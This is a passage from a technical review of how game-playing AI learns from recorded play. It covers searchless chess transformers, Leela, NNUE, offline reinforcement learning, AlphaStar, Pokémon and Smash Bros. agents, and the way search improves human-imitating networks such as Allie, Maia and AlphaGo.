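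Memorization can't explain the results. Only 1.3% of the starting positions in the puzzle test also appear in the training data, as do 14.7% of the positions in ordinary test games, mostly from the first few moves. The researchers removed duplicate positions so that common openings would not dominate the training. When they instead sampled positions as often as they occur in human games, a small version of the network solved 49.9% of puzzles, down from 83.3%. They attribute the drop to the loss of variety.

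### Above the humans, below the engine

Ruoss and colleagues compared their networks with Stockfish and Leela in a tournament of 400 games per pair, in games on Lichess, and on 10,000 puzzles.

| Player | Search | Tournament rating | Lichess, against bots | Lichess, against humans | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 2054 | – | 88.9% |
| Network, 136 million | No | 2259 | 2156 | – | 94.5% |
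| Network, 270 million | No | 2299 | 2299 | 2895 | 95.4% |
| Leela, most probable move | No | 2292 | 2224 | – | 88.6% |
| Leela, highest-valued move | No | 2418 | 2318 | – | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 2620 | – | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the labelling engine) | Yes | 2711 | 2713 | – | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | Yes | 2935 | 2940 | – | 100.0% |

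The largest network has the same rating in two columns because the researchers used its Lichess rating against bots to set the tournament scale. The labelling engine is rated 412 points higher, which gives it an expected score of about 0.91 against the network. The network fails about 460 of the puzzles, and the labelling engine fails about 20.

The network outplays nearly all the humans whose positions it learned from, but Ruoss and colleagues don't claim that it surpassed its teacher. In discussing the risks of their work, they write that the method is "unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle", and they regard this as a reason not to expect dangerous new capabilities from it.

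The labelling engine is weaker than Stockfish at its best because it spends 50 milliseconds on every legal move, including hopeless ones. Stockfish's rating rose by 224 points when it could divide roughly the same total time among the moves in its usual way.

Errors in Stockfish's labels don't seem to be the main thing holding the network back, though. A small network solved 84.0% of puzzles when trained on labels that Stockfish produced with the original limit of 50 milliseconds per move, 85.4% with 100 milliseconds, 84.3% with 200 and 83.3% with 500. If label errors were the main problem, better labels should have helped more. The network more likely loses strength because it can't reproduce everything that Stockfish finds by searching. Making the network larger helps less and less. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 tournament points, but doubling the size again added only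 40. The paper leaves open whether an even larger network would close the gap.

### Won games and single blunders

The network reached its 2895 rating with help from Stockfish during play. Because every forced mate counts as 100%, the labels don't distinguish a mate in three moves from a mate in five. In overwhelming positions the network also put many moves in the top bin. It would then drift between winning plans, and sometimes it drew or lost. When the network scores its five best moves above 99%, the program therefore uses Stockfish to confirm the scores and plays whichever of the five Stockfish rates highest. This check can't help in a bad position, but it can secure points the network might otherwise have lost.

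A second rule deals with draws by repetition. The network receives almost no information about earlier moves, so the program sets a move's value to 50% if it would produce the same position for the third time. The program still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.

Chess masters who reviewed the games described an aggressive style with frequent sacrifices, which worked well against humans. Most losses to bots came from a single tactical blunder. In one game, the network captured a pawn on h3 with its bishop and lost the bishop to a simple pawn advance. In another, it gave up a rook for a knight in a position it evaluated as better for Black but Stockfish evaluated as better for White. On the next move, the network's evaluation matched Stockfish's. Looking one or two moves further ahead might have prevented the error.

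The rating against humans comes from only 174 games, and people chose whether to play the bot. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, questioned the grandmaster label. Its author later added that unpublished results from the researchers supported the bot's strength. One reader commented that most grandmasters have Lichess blitz ratings of 2600 to 2800, which would put the bot above them in that pool. But *Beyond Search-Imitation* avoids the word "grandmaster" for all networks of this kind because nobody has tested them at classical time controls, where players have hours to think. In October 2024, Ruoss and colleagues replaced the paper's original title with one that mentions neither grandmasters nor the absence of search.

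### Evaluations teach more than best moves

Ruoss and colleagues also tested how much the network's playing strength depends on what it copies from the engine. Using a million games and the smallest network, they compared three training targets: Stockfish's value for every legal move, its value for each position, and its preferred move (behavioural cloning). The ratings below show each network's lead over the one trained by behavioural cloning.

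| Training target | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move | Lead, same games | Lead, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of every legal move | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of each position | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Stockfish's best move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

A million games contain about 55 million distinct positions but 1.6 billion legal moves, so the first network had roughly thirty times as many training examples as the others. In the last column, all three networks learned from 40 million examples. The gap between the two value networks disappeared, but the cloned network stayed about 250 points behind them. The difference in data therefore accounts for about half of the original 492-point gap.

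The rest probably reflects what each label contains. A best-move label for the position after 3.Qh5 might be 3...g6, which doesn't indicate that 3...Qe7 is also playable or that 3...Nf6 loses at once. This matters most when the network misses the best move. The cloned network chose Stockfish's favourite move almost as often as the network trained on position values, yet it was much weaker, presumably because its other choices were worse. Its ranking of the legal moves also agreed with Stockfish's much less than the other network's did. The researchers suspect that training on Stockfish's preferences over all moves, not just its first choice, would largely close the gap, but they didn't test this.

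The method of choosing a move may also contribute. The cloned network runs once per position, while the others evaluate every possible move separately. In the DeepMind tournament, Leela's network gained 126 points, with no change in training, when it chose moves by value instead of playing the most probable one. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes choosing by value as "emulating a search of depth 1".

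Copying an engine's best moves remains a weak method even with a large network. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on more than 500 million of ChessBench's best moves. It earned a Lichess bullet rating of about 1550, near the middle of the human players, and solved 58.8% of a set of 1,000 puzzles. An exact comparison with DeepMind's network isn't possible because the rating is for bullet chess and the puzzle set is different, but the transformer was clearly far weaker than the engine whose moves it copied.

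### Positions unlike those in human games

The human games in ChessBench influence the network's skill because they determine which positions it trains on. Ruoss and colleagues tested their 9-million-parameter network on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns before each game. Its rating against bots was 1539, compared with 2054 in standard chess. Lichess rates the two games separately, so the 515-point difference only roughly measures how much weaker the network is at Chess960.

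Mészáros and colleagues did a more detailed study with their cloned network. Before training it, they removed all positions that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested whether the network would still make legal moves in such positions, and good ones, using a program that did not filter out illegal moves.

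The network mostly followed the rules of chess in unfamiliar positions. It always moved legally in test positions that resembled its training data, and at least 96% of the time in shuffled starting positions and in the kinds of position removed from that data. Even on artificial boards with as many as 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal. Its skill transferred less evenly. It solved 54.7% of puzzles with unfamiliar combinations of pieces, not much below its 58.8% on ordinary puzzles, but chose Stockfish's top move only 2% of the time on the boards crowded with knights.

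The loss was larger in whole games. The network played tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, numbered from 0 to 4. In standard chess it came third of six, just behind level 3. In Chess960 it came fifth, just behind level 1. It finished last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black must capture every White piece. Its opponents in Horde were versions of Fairy-Stockfish, which supports chess variants. The network had learned from games in which both sides have a king to checkmate, but it still won 107 of its 500 Horde games.

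On Lichess, the same network's Chess960 rating was 1571, slightly above its bullet rating, but it did a little worse relative to other players, beating 42.9% of them instead of 48.5%. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that humans also rely on memorized openings and familiar patterns, so shuffling the pieces handicaps them too. Stockfish searches the same way in Chess960 and standard chess. A copy of its decisions from ordinary positions doesn't include that search, and it becomes less reliable as positions become less familiar.

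### Searchless networks from Leela

DeepMind's network is no longer the strongest chess player without search. Within weeks, the Leela developers reported in Lc0 (2024) that their latest networks solved more puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800 than DeepMind's did. Later that year, Monroe and Chalmers rated a Leela-style network at 2347 when it played its most probable move and 2385 when it chose by value, on a scale that fixed DeepMind's at 2299. The 2026 version by Monroe and colleagues reached 2374 and 2466, respectively. It should score about 72% against DeepMind's network when it chooses by value, and it needs less than a fiftieth of that network's computation per move when it plays its most probable move.

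These networks learn from games that an earlier Leela network of about 100 million parameters played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. One output of each new network is trained to predict the share of the search that each move received, and another is trained to predict the result of the game. The earlier network also improved through self-play, so its skill did not come from human games. Monroe and colleagues found that changing the type of network that generated the games made almost no difference to the networks trained on them. They infer that the strength of the demonstrator, including its search, matters far more than the type of network it uses.

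A searchless network of this kind can occasionally evaluate a position better than a much stronger engine. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, playing Stockfish, built a fortress, a defensive setup that the opponent can't break down. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still put its advantage at seven pawns, and its estimate stayed above three pawns for more than a hundred moves. Their searchless network gave a 76% probability of a draw, and the game was drawn. But Stockfish was not this network's teacher, so the example doesn't show a network evaluating a position better than its own teacher.

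*Beyond Search-Imitation* argues that a search is a poor model for a player that can't search. A search divides its computation among moves worth examining, while a player without search needs the move that is safest to play unchecked. The training games also come from a stronger player, so a network that imitates them reaches positions the stronger player would have avoided. To correct both problems, the researchers had the 2374-rated network play against itself without search and learn from the results. Its best version gained about 17 rating points, give or take 8.

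Most of the puzzle mistakes that this practice corrected were near misses. In 71% of the positions where the original network chose wrongly, the right move was its second choice. The two best versions never found a solution that the original network had given a probability below 5%. Training directly on puzzle solutions raised puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered the network's rating in whole games by 258 points.

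For these networks too, there is little evidence from games against humans. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that Leela's network won all five games against one player rated above 2100. A rating of 2100 is well below grandmaster level.

### Can a student beat its labelling engine?

A student network could in principle outplay the engine that labelled its data if the engine's errors varied from position to position and the network averaged them out. No searchless network in these studies has done so. The tests with longer labelling times suggest that this is because the network loses more by failing to reproduce the engine's good evaluations than it could gain by averaging out the bad ones.

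Giving a student network and its teacher the same amount of search can widen the gap between them. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) trained small networks to copy a larger one. The strongest student was 176 points weaker than its teacher when each could make 25 searches per move. With 250 searches each, the gap grew to 258 points, because the extra search made better use of the teacher's more accurate predictions. The gap narrowed to 38 points when the student made 58 searches per move, which took as much total computation as the teacher's 25.

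Stockfish itself is the clearest example of a student that beat its teacher. Until August 2020, it evaluated positions with a formula that experts had written by hand, and searched ahead to compensate for the formula's mistakes. Its developers then kept the search program but replaced the formula with NNUE, a small neural network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions "at moderate search depth". Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports 60,000 games between the two versions with equal thinking time. The new version won 24,193, drew 27,264 and lost 8,543, a lead of about 93 rating points. A second test of 40,000 games gave a lead of 89.

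The gain comes from adding new search to the results of earlier searches. Each label included the result of looking several moves ahead, and the network learned to estimate that result from the position alone. The new version applies these estimates at the end of each line it searches, so it effectively looks further ahead than it did with the old formula. This more than made up for the network's slowness, which roughly halved the search speed, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

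Imitation may not account for the whole gain in this example, because early networks used a mixture of supervised and reinforcement learning, according to the wiki. The student also needed search to win. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) describes a similar result in xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where an engine with a trained network won 65% of its games against its previous handcrafted version. The training data apparently came from a very simple evaluation that assigns points to pieces according to their squares. The new engine avoided basic opening traps that had regularly caught the old one.

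## What can be gained when the record also shows who won?

Results let a model learn which moves win instead of which moves are common. This requires no new games and no engine to evaluate positions. It helps most with mistakes that many players share, like the trap in the earlier example that caught 55% of players and every greedy copy of them. Suppose the players who fall for it still win 10% of their games, while the 45% who choose the sound move win half of theirs. The sound move then appears in 80% of the wins, so a greedy model trained only on the wins always plays it.

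### Copying winners and asking for a win

The simplest way to use results is to discard the records with poor results and imitate the rest, which is called filtered behavioural cloning. Result conditioning keeps every record but gives the model each game's result as an extra input, much as rating conditioning does with ratings. During play, the program always sets this input to a win. The best-known version is the Decision Transformer, which predicts each action from the preceding situations and actions and the score still to be achieved.

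When a game can only end in a win or a loss, a model conditioned on winning should behave almost identically to one trained only on winners' moves, because both learn how often winners chose each move. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) compared the two methods on simulated robots. Across nine datasets of walking and running, plain imitation had an average normalized score of 38.7, the Decision Transformer 75.4, and imitation of only the best 10% of records 78.2. On two object-handling tasks, their success rates were 45%, 86% and 89%. An earlier paper, *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), recommended the Decision Transformer for poor data with rare rewards, but compared it only with unfiltered imitation and a value-based method.

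Either method can teach a model to repeat lucky moves instead of good ones. Suppose a quiet move always leads to a draw, while an unsound sacrifice wins 10% of games and loses the rest. Every recorded win comes from the sacrifice, so a model trained only on wins, or conditioned on a win, always sacrifices. It scores 0.10 points per game, while the quiet move would score 0.50. Filtering discards the nine losses for each win, which would show that the sacrifice is a bad bet, and the conditioned model has learned to associate those losses with the input for a loss. Chess has no built-in randomness, but an unsound sacrifice works only if the opponent misses the refutation, which is luck from the learner's point of view.

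### Joining one player's opening to another's endgame

Copying winners also treats each game as wholly good or bad, although most games contain both good and bad play. Suppose Boris's opening leads to a promising endgame in 90% of his games, but he wins only 30% of those endgames. Anna's opening leads to one in only 30% of her games, but she wins 90% of those. They lose all their other games, so each wins 27% overall. If each contributes 1,000 games, the record contains 1,200 promising endgames, 900 from Boris and 300 from Anna.

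A value-based learner judges each choice by what followed it. In promising endgames, Anna's technique won 270 times out of 300 and Boris's 270 times out of 900, so the learner prefers Anna's and values these endgames at 90%. It then works backwards to the opening. Boris's opening is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and Anna's 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%. The learner therefore plays Boris's opening and Anna's endgame, and wins three times as often as either player. Researchers call this stitching. The general rule for the value of move *y* in position *x* is

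$$Q(x,y)=\sum_{x'}P(x'|x,y)\,\max_{y'}Q(x',y')$$

where *x′* is the next position the learner faces, *P* is its probability, and a finished game counts as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

| Learner | Uses Boris's opening | Uses Anna's endgame technique | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copy at temperature 1 | 50% | 25% | 27% |
| Copy of wins, or conditioned on winning, at temperature 1 | 50% | 50% | 36% |
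| Value-based learner | 100% | 100% | 81% |

Plain imitation mostly copies Boris in the endgame because he reached more endgames. Copying only the wins helps a little, but Anna and Boris each won 270 games, so the learner can't tell from the wins alone which of them to follow in each phase. Stitching Boris's opening to Anna's endgame also depends on overlap between their records. If Anna never reached the kind of endgame that Boris's opening produces, the learner would have no evidence that her technique works there.

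Some value-based methods stay close to imitation, using values only to decide which moves to copy. They calculate a move's advantage, which is its value minus the average value of the moves the policy would choose. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Grigsby, Xie et al., 2025) tested a version that copies a recorded move only if its advantage is positive. In the example, the average win rate in promising endgames is 45%, so Anna's technique has an advantage of 45 points and Boris's has an advantage of −15. The learner ignores Boris's endgames but still copies his openings, even from games he lost.

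### Moves that nobody recorded

The main weakness of learning from a fixed record is that it doesn't show the value of moves no player tried, and learners tend to overrate them. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves. Players have tried three, and the best of those wins 50% of the time. The other 27 would each win only 30% of the time, but the network has to estimate their values from similar positions, and its errors have a standard deviation of 15 points. The highest of 27 such estimates averages about 60%, so the learner usually picks an untried move worth 30% over a known one worth 50%. The inflated value then spreads to earlier positions as the learner works backwards. A learner limited to a fixed record can't play the move in new games, see it lose, and correct the estimate.

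Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, divide the standard remedies into two families. One keeps the policy close to the recorded choices. A simple example is TD3+BC, which *Expert or not?* (2025) describes for continuous actions such as the force on a robot's joint. It chooses the policy π that maximizes the average of

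$$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2$$

where *a* is the recorded action in situation *s*. The first term rewards a high estimated value, the second penalizes distance from what the demonstrator did, and λ sets the balance.

The other family of methods makes the value estimates deliberately pessimistic. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) explains that Conservative Q-Learning penalizes the overestimation of unseen actions. Kumar and colleagues analyse a method that subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of each choice, with a smaller penalty for choices that appear more often in the record. For example, if the penalty were 50/√*n* percentage points for a move recorded *n* times, a move seen 100 times would lose 5 points and one seen four times would lose 25.

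Another safeguard is to improve the demonstrators' policy only once. The learner estimates how well the recorded players do from each position and adjusts their policy accordingly, but never estimates the value of its own new policy. All these safeguards also limit how far a learner can surpass its demonstrators, because they discourage strong untried moves as much as weak ones.

### StarCraft II

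The main test on human records used StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only the parts of the map near their own units. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained DeepMind's AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3,500 on the game's own scale, the top 22%. They then fine-tuned it on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. In the matchup they tested, fine-tuning raised the win rate against the strongest built-in bot they used from 87% to 96%.

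The resulting agent, AlphaStar Supervised, played anonymously online and reached an average rating of 3,699, higher than 84% of human players. That average matches the ratings of the three fine-tuned versions, one for each race in the game, so it includes the benefit of learning from wins.

After training only on human games, AlphaStar was better than 84% of all players but weaker than most of its demonstrators. About 16% of players were rated above it, and 22% were rated highly enough for their games to be included in the record, so nearly three quarters of the eligible players were stronger. It was also rated at least 2,500 points below the players whose wins it was trained on in the final stage of imitation. Limits on how fast it could act and react may explain some of the gap. It reached grandmaster level only after further training against other versions of itself.

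In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) tested how much more a learner could get from the record alone. Their dataset contains about 1.4 million games by players rated above 3,500, or 2.8 million records counting each player's side separately. Agents may not learn from new games. The most successful methods without search, offline actor-critic methods, start from an imitation policy. They then make recorded actions more likely if the estimated chance of winning rose afterwards, and less likely if it fell. The estimates come from a fixed network trained to predict the outcomes of the recorded games.

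| Agent | How it uses results | Elo | Wins against built-in bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar Supervised, one network for all races, no fine-tuning | Not at all | 1171 | 75% |
| New imitation agent | Not at all | 1380 | 88% |
| New imitation agent, fine-tuned | Copies strong players' wins | 1485 | 95% |
| Offline actor-critic | Value estimates | 1548 | 98% |
| Emphatic offline actor-critic | Value estimates, reweighted for stability | 1563 | 97% |
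| MuZero Supervised with search | Value estimates and search during play | 1578 | 95% |

The last three agents won 90%, 93% and 90% of their games against the version of AlphaStar Supervised in the table. More than half of this advantage came from better imitation. The emphatic agent is 392 points ahead of that version, and the new imitation agent, which ignores results, is already 209 points ahead. Fine-tuning on strong players' wins adds 105 points, and the emphatic agent is another 78 points higher. Its lead of 183 points over the new imitation agent corresponds to an expected score of about 0.74.

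Mathieu and colleagues did not test these agents against people. The 2019 agents with fine-tuning and a separate network for each race scored 1545 on the same scale. If those 2019 agents were the ones rated 3,699 online, the best offline agents are probably about as strong against humans, which would put them well within the range of their demonstrators.

At a temperature of 1, the imitation agent beat the built-in bot in 84% of games, while the offline actor-critic, which learned from game results, won 93%. Reducing the temperature to 0.8 raised these win rates to 88% and 98%.

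Strict filtering lowered the win rate because it left too little data. An imitation agent trained on all 2.8 million records won 84% of games against the bot. Training only on the 65,000 records of players rated above 6,000 reduced that to 65%, and using only the winning half of those records reduced it to 51%. An agent trained on all the records and then fine-tuned on about 22,000 wins by players rated above 6,200 won 89%.

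Several methods that had worked on smaller problems failed. Conditioning on a win made no noticeable difference, which the researchers attribute to unpredictable opponents and the method's inability to stitch together good play from different games. Q-learning, which learns a value for every action, never beat the bot. Other methods based on action values won 83–84% of games, no better than imitation. With about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, the record covers only a tiny fraction of the choices. The actor-critic method also got worse when it estimated values for its own changing policy instead of the recorded players' policy.

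The result of a game is also a weak guide to the quality of play. Mathieu and colleagues point out that the winner of a game between two beginners would consistently lose to the loser of a professional match.

### Pokémon and Super Smash Bros.

Grigsby and colleagues found a clearer advantage for value estimates in competitive Pokémon, a turn-based game with hidden information and a lot of chance. They reconstructed 475,000 human battles from public logs and trained networks of up to 200 million parameters. Offline reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation on the same data, although its variants performed similarly.

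Some of the difference came from faulty labels. The logs omit choices that had no effect on the battle, so the researchers filled them in with a small network's guesses. With more accurate guesses, an imitation model with 15 million parameters outperformed one with 200 million, but it still fell short of the value-based models. Those models did not improve noticeably with the better labels, presumably because they had already learned to avoid the bad choices.

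The strongest agent that learned only from human battles had a 41–58% chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent, depending on the version of the game. The best human players have a 74–90% chance. The agent was therefore an average player, much weaker than its best demonstrators. Adding battles between AI agents to the record raised the chance of winning to 64–80%.

*Faynt* (Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2026) trained two networks on about 840,000 human replays of Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fast fighting game, and then shifted the training towards wins by highly ranked players. The larger network's win rate in 152 games against other programs rose from 45.4% to 80.9%. The smaller network's rose from 32.2% to 69.7%, with additional training on the larger one's predictions. The later training also included ordinary games at a lower learning rate, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit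 of copying winners.

The improved small network won 69.7% of its games, compared with 45.4% for the original large one, even though it was slightly worse at predicting what the average recorded player would do. Accuracy in predicting the moves of high-ranked winners was a better guide to strength. Among the four networks before and after this training, those with the lowest prediction error on these moves won the most games.

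### When is imitation enough?

Kumar and colleagues compare guarantees on how far each method falls short of the best possible policy. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limits are

$$\text{imitation: }(C-1)H+\frac{SH}{N}\qquad\text{offline RL: }\sqrt{\frac{CSH}{N}}+\frac{CSH}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of recorded choices, *S* the number of distinct situations and *H* a measure of the task's length. *C* is the largest ratio between how often the best policy makes a choice and how often that choice appears in the record. In the example of Anna and Boris, *C* is 6. The best policy uses Anna's technique in a promising endgame in 90% of games, but only 15% of the recorded games contain this combination.

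More data can't reduce the first term for imitation, but both terms for offline reinforcement learning shrink towards zero as the record grows. They shrink only if *C* is finite, which means the demonstrators must have made, at least occasionally, every choice that the best policy needs. If the record comes entirely from a perfect player, *C* is 1 and value estimates have no general advantage over imitation. The analysis assumes a limited set of situations and a pessimistic learner, so it can't predict the results of large networks in detail.

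Newer results are more favorable to imitation than these formulas. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) reports a 2024 proof by Foster and colleagues that, under certain conditions, the amount of data imitation needs doesn't grow with the length of the task. One condition is that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as most networks do. The proof concerns matching an expert, so it doesn't show that an imitator can surpass one.

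A more flexible policy can also narrow the gap. In simulated robot tests, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that imitation performed about as well as many popular offline methods when its network could represent several distinct good actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends imitation as the first baseline for any offline study. If a more elaborate method can't beat it, the record may lack the necessary information, or the learner may be overfitting its value estimates.

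### Rankings and demonstrators of unknown skill

Some records have no results, but a person can still rank the demonstrations from worst to best. In 2019, Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from such rankings. A network gives every situation a score and adds up the scores over each demonstration. If demonstrations *A* and *B* have totals *R_A* and *R_B*, the predicted probability that *B* is better is

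$$\frac{e^{R_B}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}$$

and training raises this probability for pairs in which *B* has the higher rank. If the network identifies what distinguishes better demonstrations from worse ones, its reward may keep rising for behaviour better than any of them.

T-REX is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the demonstrator's goal, expressed as a reward, instead of copying the actions. A second learner then practises to maximize that reward. On Atari games and simulated robots, this learner often more than doubled the best demonstration's score. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that inverse reinforcement learning can match or exceed the demonstrator's performance. But the practice requires new attempts at the task, so the improvement doesn't come from the record alone.

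Without results or rankings, a learner has to infer skill from the choices themselves. An earlier method, ILEED, estimates each demonstrator's expertise but assumes that mistakes are uniformly random, like those of the erratic player in Zhang and colleagues' theory. Pan and colleagues' method compares demonstrators with one another and also allows for mistakes that follow a pattern. In their tests it performed about as well as methods that learned only from the good demonstrations, though it too needed practice.

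According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), most methods for mixed-quality data estimate quality only coarsely, for instance by giving each whole record a single weight. Such a method could weight Anna and Boris equally because both win 27% of their games, even though each is better to imitate in a different phase.

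## How much do search and self-play add to imitation of humans?

Game results show which recorded moves tended to win, but not how the players found them. Someone who answers 3.Qh5 with 3...g6 may have first considered 3...Nf6 and rejected it because 4.Qxf7 is mate, but the record contains only 3...g6. Search can replace some of the missing calculation, and even a small amount of search makes a network trained on human games much stronger.

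The missing calculation seems to matter most when the demonstrators are strong. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) notes that models trained only to imitate Go players had played no better than mid-level experts on online servers, even though they learned from the games of top experts and masters.

### How the search works

The search uses a policy and a value estimate, both learned from human games, which can come from two networks or from two outputs of one. The usual method is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one line at a time. Each pass starts from the current position. At every position *x* already in the tree, the program follows the move *y* with the highest

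$$Q(x,y)+c\,f(y|x)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(x)}}{1+N(x,y)}$$

where *f*(*y*|*x*) is the policy's probability, *N*(*x*, *y*) is the number of earlier passes that tried the move, and *N*(*x*) is the total for all moves in that position. *Q* is the average result of those earlier passes for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The second term sends early passes towards moves that humans often play, and it shrinks as the program keeps trying the same move.

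When a pass reaches a new position, the value network estimates the result, or the rules determine it if the game is over. The program includes this result in the average for each move along the line, then begins another pass. After a set number of passes, it plays the move it tried most often, or picks one at random with probability proportional to how often it tried each move.

Suppose the policy gives 3...g6 a probability of 45% and 3...Nf6 a probability of 30%, the value network gives every reply a value of 0 (even), and *c* is 1. The first pass through 3...Nf6 records a 0. The second goes one move deeper, to White's most likely answer, 4.Qxf7, which is checkmate and counts as −1 for Black under the rules, so the average for 3...Nf6 drops to −0.5. After two passes through each move, 3...g6 scores 0 + 0.45 × 2/3 = 0.30 and 3...Nf6 scores −0.5 + 0.30 × 2/3 = −0.30, so the search turns to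 other moves.

Search can therefore correct the shared mistakes that greedy play repeats. But it found the mate quickly here only because players with White rarely miss it. A short search may never examine the refutation of a bad move if the policy gives that refutation a very low probability.

### Allie

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* applies this method to Allie, a network with 355 million parameters trained on 91 million Lichess blitz games from 2022. Allie predicts the next move, the result of the game, and how long the player will think. Thinking times in the archive reflect calculation that is not visible in the moves, and Allie's predictions of them correlate with the actual times at about 0.70.

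The researchers tested four versions of Allie on Lichess, along with a combination of the Maia networks that matched each opponent's level. The programs played 7,483 games against 2,412 people. The table gives each program's performance rating against weak and strong opponents, and the average gap between its performance and its opponents' ratings.

| Program | How it chooses a move | Against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players | Average gap |
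|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest network | No search | 1251 | 2138 | 146 |
| Allie, policy only | Samples at temperature 1, set to the opponent's rating | 1134 | 2136 | 127 |
| Allie, greedy | Most probable move, always set to 2500 | 1799 | 2260 | 328 |
| Allie, fixed search | Policy with 50 passes per move | 1180 | 2318 | 80 |
| Allie, adaptive search | Policy with an average of 50 passes, and more where a human would think longer | 1196 | 2528 | 49 |

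Greedy Allie was set to imitate a 2500-rated player, but performed 240 points below that level against such players. It lost 75% of its games against people rated above 2400. Greedy play was worth 124 points over sampling from the policy, and adaptive search was worth another 268. (The greedy version's 1799 against weak players understates its strength, because a performance rating can't rise much further once a program wins nearly every game.)

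With adaptive search, Allie played about evenly with players stronger than 99.6% of those on Lichess, although it had learned only from human games. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* calls this grandmaster level, but 2500 is a grandmaster threshold on FIDE's scale, and Lichess ratings tend to be higher. The result is also not transcendence, since the archive includes games by players rated well above 2500. It does show that a few dozen passes of search can close a gap that neither a higher rating setting nor a lower temperature closed.

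The fixed and adaptive searches used the same amount of computation on average, but adaptive search performed 210 points better against the strongest opponents. The researchers attribute this to extra calculation in critical positions. Few people on Lichess are rated 2500, so the exact difference is uncertain. A larger imitation network seems unlikely to have matched this gain, since doubling the network's size raised its accuracy in predicting human moves by only 0.3 percentage points.

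### Search can make play more human

Maia's developers had found that Maia predicted human moves less accurately when they added search with a standard engine's settings. Jacob and colleagues tried a wider range of values for *c*, which controls how closely the search follows the human policy. They tested Maia 1900 and a Go network trained on about 73,000 professional games, using 50 search passes per move. The win rates below are for each network with search against the same network without it, over 1,000 games, with draws counting as half a win.

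| Value of *c* | Maia 1900: human moves predicted | Maia 1900: win rate | Go: human moves predicted | Go: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Search improved both strength and prediction down to *c* = 1. At *c* = 0.5, the programs were stronger still but became worse models of human players. These games used temperature 1, so some of the advantage could have come from avoiding the terrible moves that sampling occasionally produces. But at a temperature of 0.3, the win rates for *c* = 2 were still 86.1% in chess and 85.3% in Go.

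The improvement in prediction also depended on the strength of the players the network imitated. At the best setting, search added 0.2 percentage points for Maia 1100, 0.5 for Maia 1500 and 1.1 for Maia 1900. For Maia 1900, it added 0.8 points in games with three minutes per player and 2.2 in games with fifteen minutes plus fifteen seconds per move, although the second figure comes from few games. Stronger players, and players with more time, presumably calculate more, which would explain why search helps more in predicting their moves.

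This supports the earlier explanation that Maia 1900 falls short of its demonstrators because it copies their moves without their calculation. Jacob and colleagues expected that adding a well-tuned search would let Maia 1900 match 1900-rated players, but they didn't test the combination against people.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to imitate human moves and later beat one of the world's best players. Most of that improvement came after the imitation stage. In 2016 DeepMind reported that a network trained on about 30 million positions from the KGS Go server predicted the human move 57% of the time. The researchers then improved the network with reinforcement learning, in which it played against earlier versions of itself and was trained to make the moves from won games more likely. The new network beat the original in more than 80% of games.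 Without using search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program that did use search.

DeepMind then trained a value network on self-play games and combined it with a policy in a tree search. The complete program won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, a leading player of his generation, 4–1 in March 2016.

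The original policy, trained to imitate human games, guided the search better than the version improved by self-play, even though the improved version was much stronger on its own. DeepMind suggested that this was because humans consider a more varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

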